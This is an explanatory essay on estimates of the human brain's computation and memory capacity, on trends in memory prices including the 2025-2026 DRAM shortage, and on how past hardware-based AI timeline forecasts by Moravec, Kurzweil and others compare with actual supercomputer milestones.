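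The best-known evidence for a very high estimate concerns a single neuron. A neuron receives most of its signals on its dendrites, branches that spread out from the cell body. Dendrites can combine these signals in complicated ways and produce their own spikes, whereas the simplest models assume they just pass the signals along to be added up. One study of living animals found that dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body. Spikes use a lot of energy, so these dendritic spikes probably serve some purpose.

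In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to reproduce a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron with an artificial neural network. They sent random signals to the simulated neuron's synapses and trained the network to predict its response to the nearest millisecond. The network predicted the spikes very accurately and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage, but it needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

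Carlsmith calculated how much computation the large network would require. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time-steps in 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers take another 3.4 million of each. The total is roughly 20 million FLOP for each millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, it is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about two million times Carlsmith's preferred estimate.

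This estimate is probably far too high. Beniaguev and colleagues described their network's size as an upper limit and expected that a smaller one could do the same job. The network also reproduced a simulated neuron, and no one knows how closely that simulation resembles a living one. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues modelled a different type of cortical neuron and gave it signals like those in a living brain. They could predict its voltage with over 90% accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a single curve to the total.

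The brain may not need millisecond accuracy either. Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman added one spike to a large brain simulation and found that the whole pattern of firing changed within half a second. Real brains keep working even though random noise shifts the timing of their spikes. Exact timing matters in some circuits, such as those barn owls use to locate sounds, but probably not in all of them.

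The energy limit provides another argument. If the brain did 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts, each FLOP would use 10^-20 joules, enough to erase about three bits. Ordinary arithmetic needs more energy than that, so most of the network's operations must describe what the neuron does rather than correspond to useful calculations inside it. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do everything a supercomputer can.

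Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which researchers would try to teach a real neuron a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons are far more powerful than simple models imply. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that dendrites can't add very much to the computation a neuron requires. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a curve that uses 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten dendrites each apply their own curve to 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these extra steps than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

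The argument works if the program processes every input at every step, but Carlsmith's lower estimates count only the inputs that receive a spike. With 1,000 synapses and one spike per second at each, a neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. Applying a 10-FLOP curve to each of 100 dendritic branches every millisecond would add 1,000 FLOP per millisecond. Carlsmith therefore regarded dendrites as the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

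Some well-studied circuits suggest that a computer can ignore much of a cell's detail. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythm that moves the stomach's muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapses and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions uses the chemistry and shape of its dendrites to multiply two quantities, but a computer can multiply them in one operation.

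But researchers already understood the purpose of these circuits. Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, pointed out that some of the biological detail helps the circuit switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do. For most of the brain, nobody knows what a given circuit is for, so nobody can say which details a model can safely leave out.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how serious this problem is. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Schons notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that critics of brain emulation still cite the lack of a convincing digital worm. Researchers can't easily measure what each neuron does with its inputs. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post, treats this as a separate problem from scanning the brain to map its connections. Computing power isn't the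 main obstacle, since even the most demanding neuron model above would need only about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 302 neurons.

The high and low estimates differ partly because they suit different goals. Copying a particular person's brain without understanding how it works means including any detail that might matter, so the electrophysiology figure of 10^22 FLOP/s may be reasonable for that purpose. A machine that only has to do a person's job can use any method that works, and the details of neurons matter only as evidence of how hard the job is. Forecasts of human-level AI are mostly about the second kind of machine, so Moravec's and Carlsmith's estimates suit them better than those for the finer levels of emulation.

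Even Beniaguev's result supports this distinction. The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated, which would need something like 10^24 FLOP/s if applied to every neuron in the brain. Matching the behaviour of a single cell already took about a thousand times less computation than copying its biology, and matching the behaviour of a large group of cells could save much more.

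### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%. He found the arguments for numbers below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 more convincing than those for numbers above it. Many neurons seem to do redundant work, and evolution was limited to slow, unreliable parts and could not redesign the brain from scratch. Counting the activity of small parts can also overstate how much computation a machine does. A chip uses thousands of transistors for one multiplication, so counting every transistor switch as an operation would give a figure far above the chip's real FLOP/s.

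His evidence has limits. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he thought the experts who agreed to talk to him were probably more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole. Many of them said that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, depended a lot on gut feeling and training.

He presented 10^15 FLOP/s as an estimate of what would be enough, not as a measurement of the brain's speed or the minimum that a clever program would need. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks it takes to build a bridge by looking at an old one. The old bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design could need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, it has no clear equivalent in bricks.

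A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s isn't necessarily powerful enough to match the brain, even with the right software. Carlsmith assumed that it would have all the memory it needed and could move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. An H100 has about the right speed on his central estimate, but it may not have enough memory to hold everything a brain holds.

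## How storage and memory have grown, and how much the brain holds

An H100 usually comes with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Moravec estimated that the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes (TB), which is 1,250 times as much. A forecaster therefore has to repeat the calculation for memory, using a different price, growth rate and estimate of the brain's capacity.

### Disks, flash and working memory

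A hard disk stores data as magnetised spots on a spinning platter. It is cheap and keeps its contents without power, but its arm takes several thousandths of a second to reach a given spot. Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, stores data as electric charge trapped in tiny cells. It also keeps its contents without power and is much faster than a disk, but its cells wear out after many writes.

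DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory. Each cell holds one bit as a charge that leaks, so the chip has to keep refreshing it, and the data disappear when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM in a more expensive package. Manufacturers stack several thin DRAM chips and place the stack beside the processor, where a thousand or more short wires can connect the two.

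Bandwidth is the rate at which data reach the processor, in bytes per second. The last two columns of the table follow from rough figures for typical products that Ma and Patterson (2026) give in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

| Device | Capacity | Bandwidth | Power | Number needed for 100 TB | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
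| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 50 W | 25 | 17 minutes |
| Ordinary DRAM module (DDR5) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | 1,560 | 1.3 seconds |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | 2,080 | 0.03 seconds |

A running mind would need most of its data in DRAM or HBM. A synapse both stores information and takes part in the brain's processing, so a program that imitates synapses has to look up a synapse's strength whenever a spike arrives. Carlsmith estimates that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so the program would have to read the equivalent of its whole memory every one to ten seconds. Ordinary DRAM can just about do this. Flash would be 100 to 1,000 times too slow even if the program read it sequentially, and the repeated writes needed for learning would wear it out.

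Disks and flash would be good enough for backup copies and for data a mind rarely uses. The DRAM modules in the table would draw about 19 kilowatts, nearly a thousand times the power a whole brain uses.

### Prices since the 1950s

Most long series of memory prices use data collected by John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, whose prices cover DRAM and its predecessors from 1957 and disks from 1956. Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues his series with monthly prices from Amazon. It uses the lowest retail price, which is usually not what a large company pays. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) also uses McCallum's data, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

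AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* compares McCallum's data with a chart from the research firm Objective Analysis. The two sources may not be independent. The disk and flash rates in the table below are rougher than the DRAM rates.

| Memory | Period | Yearly fall in price per byte | Time to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM (McCallum) | 1957–2018 | 36% | 5.1 years |
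| DRAM (McCallum) | 2010–2018 | 15% | 14 years |
| DRAM (Objective Analysis) | 1991–2019 | 33% | 5.8 years |
| DRAM (Objective Analysis) | 2010–2019 | 12% | 18.5 years |
| Disk | long run to 2015 | 39% | 4.6 years |
| Disk | 2015–2024 | 7% | 30 years |
| Flash | 2010–2023 | about 26% | about 8 years |

The flash row assumes that consumer drives cost $2 to $3 per gigabyte in 2010 and about five cents in 2023. The first disk row comes from AI Impacts, which put disks at $30 per terabyte in 2015 and noted that the price had barely fallen since 2011. The second disk row compares that $30 with a 2024 price of $15 from *4 Technology Curves*, an anonymous website. If the older trend had continued, a terabyte would have cost about 33 cents in 2024.

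The first disk drive, which IBM demonstrated in 1956, cost $10,000 per megabyte, or $10 million per gigabyte, according to History of Information's *The IBM 305 RAMAC, the First Computer with a Hard Drive*. About sixty years later, by Computerworld's figures, a gigabyte cost two cents, 500 million times less. Computerworld describes this as an average fall of 41% a year, but at that rate disks would have become tens of trillions of times cheaper. The 41% is probably the yearly growth in bytes per dollar, which works out at about 40%.

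Nearly all of this came from packing bits more densely. IBM's first drive stored a few thousand bits per square inch and the later ones stored 1.33 trillion, a few hundred million times as many. A drive needs a motor, an arm and a case however much it stores, so its price per byte falls about as fast as its density rises.

Journalists named this growth Kryder's law after Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, because for some years density grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip. In 2009 Kryder projected that if density grew 40% a year, a small drive would hold 40 TB and cost $40 by 2020. Density grew about 15% a year over the next five years, and $40 still bought less than 3 TB in 2024.

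The magnetic grains had become so small that ordinary heat could flip them and erase the data. Engineers can use materials that resist flipping, but then the drive has to heat each spot with a laser to write on it. Drives that do this weren't sold in quantity until the 2020s. Floods in Thailand closed several disk factories in late 2011, which partly explains why prices stopped falling that year.

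DRAM slowed for a similar reason. Each cell needs to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably, which makes the cell hard to shrink. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten years. Flash has avoided much of this problem because manufacturers can build its cells in many layers, and its capacity still doubles every three years.

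### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory prices began to rise steeply in late 2025, as AI companies bought large amounts of memory for their data centers and manufacturers moved their best production lines to HBM and server DRAM, leaving less for everyone else. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45 to 50% in the last quarter of 2025 and would rise another 55 to 60% in the next. Slashdot's *Memory Prices Have Nearly Doubled Since Last Quarter* (2026) relays figures from Counterpoint, a rival firm, that show a larger increase, with the price of a 64 GB server module going from $450 to over $900 in one quarter.

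Retail prices then rose too. Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026) found that 32 GB of DDR5 memory on sale for $90 in July 2025 cost $459 in August 2026, and that the cheapest 32 GB available cost $379, or about $12 per gigabyte. Flash prices rose less, by 50 to 100%, according to TechSpot (2026).

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. This implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high (4.69 / 1.04), although part of the increase may reflect a shift towards expensive high-bandwidth memory. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026) reports that long-term contracts limit the price of nearly half the memory that North American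 cloud companies are buying, which gives some large buyers protection against further rises.

Prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast price rises of 10 to 15% for DRAM and 15 to 20% for flash in the last quarter. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise in DRAM prices of 8 to 31% over the year. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters. The head of SK Hynix, which profits when customers believe memory will be scarce, expects demand to exceed supply beyond 2030.

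TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. A forecast based only on the price of arithmetic now leaves out much of a machine's cost.

The surge badly distorts an extrapolation by changing both the starting price and the growth rate. The cheapest DRAM cost about 4.2 times as much in August 2026 as in July 2025. If its price now falls by 15% a year, as it did in the 2010s, it will take nearly nine years to return to its July 2025 level. At the long-run rate of 36%, it would take a little over three. The programmer Daniel Lemire, whose charts TechSpot describes, found that memory prices had returned to their 2007 level. A forecaster who measured growth over that period would get an R of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula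 would divide by zero and give no date.

The peak price and a growth rate that ends at the peak are both poor guides to the 2030s. According to Slashdot's summary of Counterpoint's figures, DRAM makers' operating margins had already reached about 60% at the end of 2025. If the server module that then doubled in price cost no more to make, its margin would have risen to about 80%. The surge is therefore mostly profit, which competition from new factories can remove. Ma and Patterson also expect ordinary DRAM to start getting cheaper again in the long term. A forecaster could reasonably use today's price for the next few years and the price before the surge for later dates, with growth at the slow pace of the 2010s.

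### How much the brain holds

Moravec assumed that the brain stores most of its information in synapses, and that each synapse has enough distinguishable states to hold "one byte's worth", which would be 256. With 10^14 synapses, the brain would hold 10^14 bytes.

A team led by Thomas Bartol and Terrence Sejnowski at the Salk Institute later measured how many states a synapse might have. They reconstructed a piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, in three dimensions. According to R&D World, in about 10% of cases an axon had formed two synapses with the same receiving neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so they should be the same size if the brain sets synapse size precisely. Their sizes differed by only about 8%.

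The largest synapses were about 60 times the size of the smallest, according to the Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*, and the researchers divided that range into 26 sizes. Neighbouring sizes are then about 17% apart, roughly twice the typical mismatch within a pair, so they are fairly easy to tell apart. A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store log2(26), or 4.7, bits, while researchers had previously assumed one or two.

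*New Technique Shows Brain Can Store Much More Data* describes a later study from Sejnowski's laboratory that found 24 categories and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. The upper figure is close to log2(24), the most bits that 24 categories can hold. The number of bits is lower if some categories are more common than others.

At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses hold 59 TB and 10^15 hold 590 TB. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* puts the brain's capacity at about a quadrillion bytes, or 1,000 TB, which would require 1.7 × 10^15 synapses. That is more synapses than Carlsmith's highest estimate and 17 times the number implied by the article's figures of 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each.

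In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the Landauer of the energy limit) based his estimate on experiments in which people studied text, pictures or other material and were then tested on it. They retained roughly two bits for each second of study, whatever the material. He extended that rate over a lifetime, with some allowance for forgetting, and arrived at about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. Moravec's figure of 10^14 bytes is 800,000 times as large. Storing that much in 70 years would take about 360,000 bits every second, day and night.

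The estimates differ so widely because they measure different things. Bartol estimates capacity, the most that synapses could hold if each one varied independently and used all its sizes. Landauer estimates how much learned information a test can detect, which leaves out most of what a person can do but not describe, such as recognising a face or keeping their balance. The brain may also spread each memory over a great many synapses so that it survives when some of them change, in which case the brain's capacity would far exceed the amount of information it holds.

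AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* puts the brain's storage capacity at 10 to 100 TB, a range from an article by the journalist Forrest Wickman on what computational neuroscientists generally believe. The guesses he found ran from 1 TB to 2,500 TB. AI Impacts' own count of synapses gives 180 to 320 TB at one byte per synapse, but the group kept the lower range because it was the common view. The group also warned that some synapses may not store information and that the brain may store some information outside synapses.

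All of these figures leave out the storage needed to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, nearly eight times as many as Bartol's 4.7 for the synapse's strength. Listing every connection separately would take about 460 TB for the list alone. Most connections are between nearby neurons, so a program could shorten the addresses considerably, but a synapse-by-synapse copy could easily need several times Moravec's 100 TB.

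A brain may take much less memory to specify than to run. Moravec pointed out that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, so it can't list the connections of 100 billion neurons and must describe general patterns. Adding Landauer's estimate of 10^9 bits for what a person learns still gives less than a gigabyte. But a computer would have to expand that description into a working network, which might need terabytes.

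A reasonable rough estimate is that a machine that imitates the brain's synapses would need 10^14 bytes. A program that does what the brain does in another way might need far less, but nobody has a good method for estimating how much less.

### What a brain's worth of memory costs

AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) estimated that storing the contents of a brain would cost $300 to $3,000, based on 10 to 100 TB at $30 per terabyte. Moravec's figure of 10^14 bytes (100 TB) corresponds to the top of that range.

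At the 2024 disk price, 10^14 bytes would cost $1,500. Disks have since become more expensive too, though reliable current prices are hard to find. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article said that 8 TB drives had tripled in price over a couple of years. If that is typical, 10^14 bytes now costs about $4,500, more than it did in 2015. The table uses $15 to $45 per terabyte for disks and $12 per gigabyte for DRAM.

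| Estimate of what the brain holds | Size | On disk | In DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 125 MB | under 1 cent | $1.50 |
| AI Impacts, low end | 10 TB | $150–$450 | $120,000 |
| Bartol, 10^14 synapses | 59 TB | $880–$2,600 | $700,000 |
| Moravec | 100 TB | $1,500–$4,500 | $1.2 million |
| Bartol, 10^15 synapses | 590 TB | $8,800–$26,000 | $7 million |

AI Impacts stated that its prices were for secondary storage, meaning disks. For a mind that has to run, the relevant price is that of DRAM, which is several hundred times higher. In July 2025, the 100 TB that Moravec estimated as the brain's capacity would have cost about $280,000 in DRAM.

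This makes memory more expensive than processing. On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, matching the brain's computation takes one H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025. At August 2026 prices, 100 TB of ordinary DRAM costs as much as 46 H100s. HBM is even more expensive. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, so 100 TB would cost $2.4 million to $4.4 million, excluding the processor.

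### Moravec's ratio

Moravec noticed that computers had kept about the same ratio of memory to speed throughout their history. The earliest had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations a second, and the largest supercomputers of his day could have a trillion bytes and do a trillion calculations a second. The ratio is about one megabyte per MIPS (million instructions per second), or one byte for each instruction per second. A computer with this ratio takes about a second to work through its whole memory at one instruction per byte.

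Moravec thought customers kept computers' memory in proportion to their speed by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on memory or on speed. Apple's first Macintosh had an eighth of a megabyte and could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes, and Moravec called it "intolerably slow" because its programs had become too large for its processor to run quickly.

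Moravec's estimates for the brain, 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes, exactly fit the rule of one megabyte per MIPS. But each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the match is less impressive than it looks. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and the same memory, the brain would have a tenth of a byte per FLOP/s.

Current AI chips have far less memory for their speed than Moravec's rule of one byte per instruction per second calls for. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of memory and does about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or one byte for every 7,800 FLOP/s. The H100 has one byte for every 12,500. If a FLOP counts as one instruction, an H100 that followed the rule would have about 1,000 TB. Even the PlayStation 3, with 256 MB, had 13 times as much memory for its speed as the B300. At 32 bits the B300 comes closer to the rule, with one byte for every 260 FLOP/s.

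Moravec allowed for exceptions, such as audio and video processors, which he wrote had many MIPS for each megabyte. AI chips descend from graphics chips and suit programs that use each number many times. For example, a company running a language model can answer many users at once and use each number it reads from memory for all of them. Identical copies of one artificial mind could share stored synapses in the same way, at least until they learned different things.

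Holding 100 TB in HBM would take about 350 B300s, which would cost $14 million at the $40,000 each assumed earlier. Together they would have nearly 800 times the computing power that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, so running a single mind would probably leave most of it unused.

Whether the same machine has enough bandwidth depends on the program. A B300 can read about 8 TB a second. A program that stored each synapse in one byte and read it only when a spike arrived would read 10 to 100 TB a second, which 13 chips could supply. A program that checked every synapse every millisecond would read 100,000 TB a second and need about 12,500 chips.

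### Why arithmetic outran memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how speed and memory grew on Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. For the top chip of each year, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.32 years, while memory size and bandwidth each doubled about every 2.7 years. Over 18 years, those rates multiply speed by about 12,000 and bandwidth by about 100. Across all the chips in their data, speed doubled every 1.43 years, and memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

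Ma and Patterson report that 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. But Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and bandwidth growth would compare much better if the end point were the B300. The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth is widest and most persistent at the low precision AI programs use.

The gap between how fast a chip can do arithmetic and how fast it can get data from memory arises partly from the chip's shape. Designers can fill the whole area with arithmetic circuits, but most of the connections to memory run across the edges. If a chip becomes twice as wide and twice as long, its area quadruples but the length of its edges only doubles. Smaller transistors widen the gap because they fit more arithmetic into the same area without adding wires to the outside. Sending data between chips also uses far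 more energy than a low-precision multiplication, so designers can't simply run every wire faster.

Tensor cores again sharply increased the rate of arithmetic, without needing a matching increase in memory bandwidth. As on the PlayStation clusters, a chip multiplying large matrices can do many calculations on the data it has already fetched. Nvidia could therefore add arithmetic circuits much faster than memory connections and still sell a chip that ran neural networks well.

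HBM has narrowed the gap. Between its introduction in 2013 and HBM4 in 2026, both the capacity and the bandwidth of a stack grew 16-fold, doubling every 3.25 years. Capacity grew because manufacturers stacked up to 16 chips instead of four and made each chip hold more. Bandwidth grew because they doubled the number of connections and ran each one eight times as fast. Taller stacks are harder to make, and HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, before most of the shortage. The price of ordinary DRAM (DDR4) fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025.

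Ma and Patterson see some promise in stacking flash chips the way manufacturers stack DRAM, as SanDisk proposed. One stack would hold 512 GB and match HBM4's read bandwidth, so about 200 stacks could hold 100 TB. The cells would still wear out, and each read would take microseconds and fetch 4,096 bytes even if the program needed fewer. Such stacks could hold the parts of a mind that seldom change, but anything the mind was learning would have to stay in DRAM.

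Memory per dollar may be the most important of these trends for a forecast. On Nvidia's top chips it grew by only 5.8% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling about every 12 years, while 16-bit arithmetic per dollar doubled every two. If a program needs enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to store what the brain holds, a tenfold error in estimating that amount would shift the forecast date by about 40 years.

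## The dates the calculation gives, and how past dates fared

Forecasters have published dates for hardware that matches the brain since the 1970s, usually counting only arithmetic and not memory. Enough of those dates have passed to test how well the method predicts hardware. This doesn't test the estimates of the brain's computing power, because a computer can reach 10^14 FLOP/s on schedule whether or not that figure is right for the brain.

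### Moravec before 1988

Moravec based his 1974 forecast on the price of a transistor, which had fallen a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second. He thought a project the size of Apollo could match that in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, but nobody funded one. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), an essay he sold to a science fiction magazine, he also wrote that engineers could make up a millionfold shortfall in computing power in ten years.

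At the end of the 1970s, Moravec expected an ordinary supercomputer to have enough power to match the human brain by around 1999. ASCI Red passed 10^12 FLOP/s in 1997, so the hardware arrived about two years early. But Moravec had already raised the brain estimate behind the forecast to 10^13 in 1988, and he was about to raise it again to 10^14.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

Later writers disagree about the date Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988), the book that made his forecast well known. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique written as imaginary conversations, has Moravec predicting "strong AI" in "2010 or thereabouts". Other readers say he predicted it for 2028.

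The book's date of 2010 is for hardware. Moravec wrote that a humanlike machine needs 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030, if computers kept improving at the same rate. That 10,000-fold drop in price takes 13.3 doublings of computing per dollar, or one every 1.5 years over about 20 years.

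Moravec expected a supercomputer to have enough hardware for human equivalence by 2010, and cheap machines to reach it by about 2028. The 2028 date comes from the heading of the same part of the book, "Human equivalence in 40 years". He also expected that the robots working alongside people in half a century, around 2038, would reason far better than humans and see and move about as well.

Yudkowsky's reading makes sense if hardware is all that matters, because AI should then arrive with the first machine that is large enough, whoever owns it. Moravec instead expected researchers to make progress on the computers they could afford, so he cared more about the $1,000 date.

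Moravec's later accounts have added to the confusion. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* gives the 1988 forecast as $10,000 computers in forty years, and in 2004 Moravec recalled it as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. At the pace he had assumed, the price of the same computing power would take about five years to fall from $10,000 to $1,000.

The supercomputer forecast came true at least five years early and at well below the predicted cost. By 2004, Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over 10^13 operations per second.

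*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) calls the forecast for a $1,000 computer "remarkably accurate". That is fair only as a compromise between two kinds of chip. The forecast was far too cautious for graphics chips, and it hasn't yet come true for the general-purpose processors that Moravec was extrapolating from. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a $699 gaming card released in 2017, 13 years before the deadline, had a peak of about 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, does 3.2 × 10^11 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of what he specified. Each instruction can do several calculations at once, which narrows the gap.

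Asked by *New York* magazine in July 2026 whether his 1988 prediction still held, Moravec replied that things were more or less on course and that it wouldn't take much longer, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026).

### The 1998 forecast and the fastest supercomputers

In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He expected supercomputers to exceed that speed within a decade and $1,000 machines to reach it in the 2020s.

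The table shows when the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list passed each power of ten on Linpack, and who has used that number as an estimate of the brain's computing power.

| Speed passed (FLOP/s) | Machine | List | Linpack score (FLOP/s) | Brain estimate at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | ASCI Red | June 1997 | 1.07 × 10^12 | Moravec, 1974 |
| 10^13 | Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 3.59 × 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 |
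| 10^14 | Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | 1.37 × 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03 × 10^15 | Carlsmith's central estimate |
| 10^16 | K computer | November 2011 | 1.05 × 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
| 10^17 | Summit | June 2018 | 1.22 × 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's range |
| 10^18 | Frontier | June 2022 | 1.10 × 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons |

Blue Gene/L reached Moravec's estimate seven years after his 1998 essay, and by the end of the decade he forecast, Roadrunner was ten times as fast as he thought a brain required. Other short-range forecasts from the period also did well. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and considers a thousandfold increase in ten years. That would have meant 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second by the end of 2007,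 and Roadrunner reached two-thirds of that speed six months later.

In September 2007, IBM manager Alfred Zollar predicted that supercomputers would match the brain's speed by 2010 (quoted in Modha, 2007, *Computers to rival humans, predicts IBM exec*). He took that speed to be 10^15 calculations per second, which IBM's Roadrunner reached in 2008.

Supercomputers became ten times faster about every 3.6 years from ASCI Red to the K computer, but only every 5.3 years from the K computer to Frontier. Extrapolating the earlier pace from 2011 would have predicted 10^18 operations per second by early 2019, more than three years too soon.

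Moravec's forecast of a $1,000 machine in the 2020s is harder to score because the result depends on how instructions are converted to FLOP. Under both conversions used here, chips at or near the target arrived in that decade. By Grace's conversion, his 10^14 instructions per second are worth about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Two of AMD's RX 7600 gaming cards, which sold for $270 each in 2023, exceed that at peak. If each instruction counts as one FLOP, $1,000 worth of average AI chips came within about 12% of the target at the end of 2025.

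The computing power Moravec predicted came from ordinary transistors, arranged in thousands of parallel cores that do low-precision arithmetic. He had counted on new components such as single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which he thought could pack in more than a thousand times as much circuitry as the chips of 1998. No commercial processor uses these components for its logic.

By 2009, Moravec had become less confident. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, quotes him as saying that cost reductions had slowed since 1990, that a home computer did about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap with the human brain would take another 20 or 30 years. This moved the date to between 2029 and 2039. Grace saw no sign of a slowdown. She put the price of computing in 2015 at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, compared with about $1 from extrapolating Moravec's chart.

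Moravec also estimated that matching the brain would require 100 TB of memory. At August 2026 DRAM prices, $1,000 buys about 83 GB, less than a thousandth of that. A complete $1,000 computer will therefore not meet both of his requirements before 2030.

He also expected a delay between the hardware and a machine that could use it. The 1998 preface gives forty years for "humanlike competence" in a $1,000 computer, and his article *Rise of the Robots* (1999) puts a robot with human intellectual abilities at 2040. That is 10 to 20 years after his date for the hardware.

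### Kurzweil

Kurzweil used the same $1,000 budget as Moravec and arrived at nearly the same date, but with much higher estimates of the brain's computing power. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he lowered the estimate to 10^16 and still expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2020.

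China's Tianhe-2 became the first supercomputer to pass 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s on Linpack in June 2013, so Kurzweil's date was about three years too early. His dates for personal computers were much further off. At the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of average AI chips had a 16-bit peak of about 8.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of his 2005 figure and about 1/230 of his 1999 one. Even counting 4-bit operations, $1,000 worth of Nvidia's B300, at an assumed $40,000 per chip, falls short of 10^16 by a factor of nearly 30.

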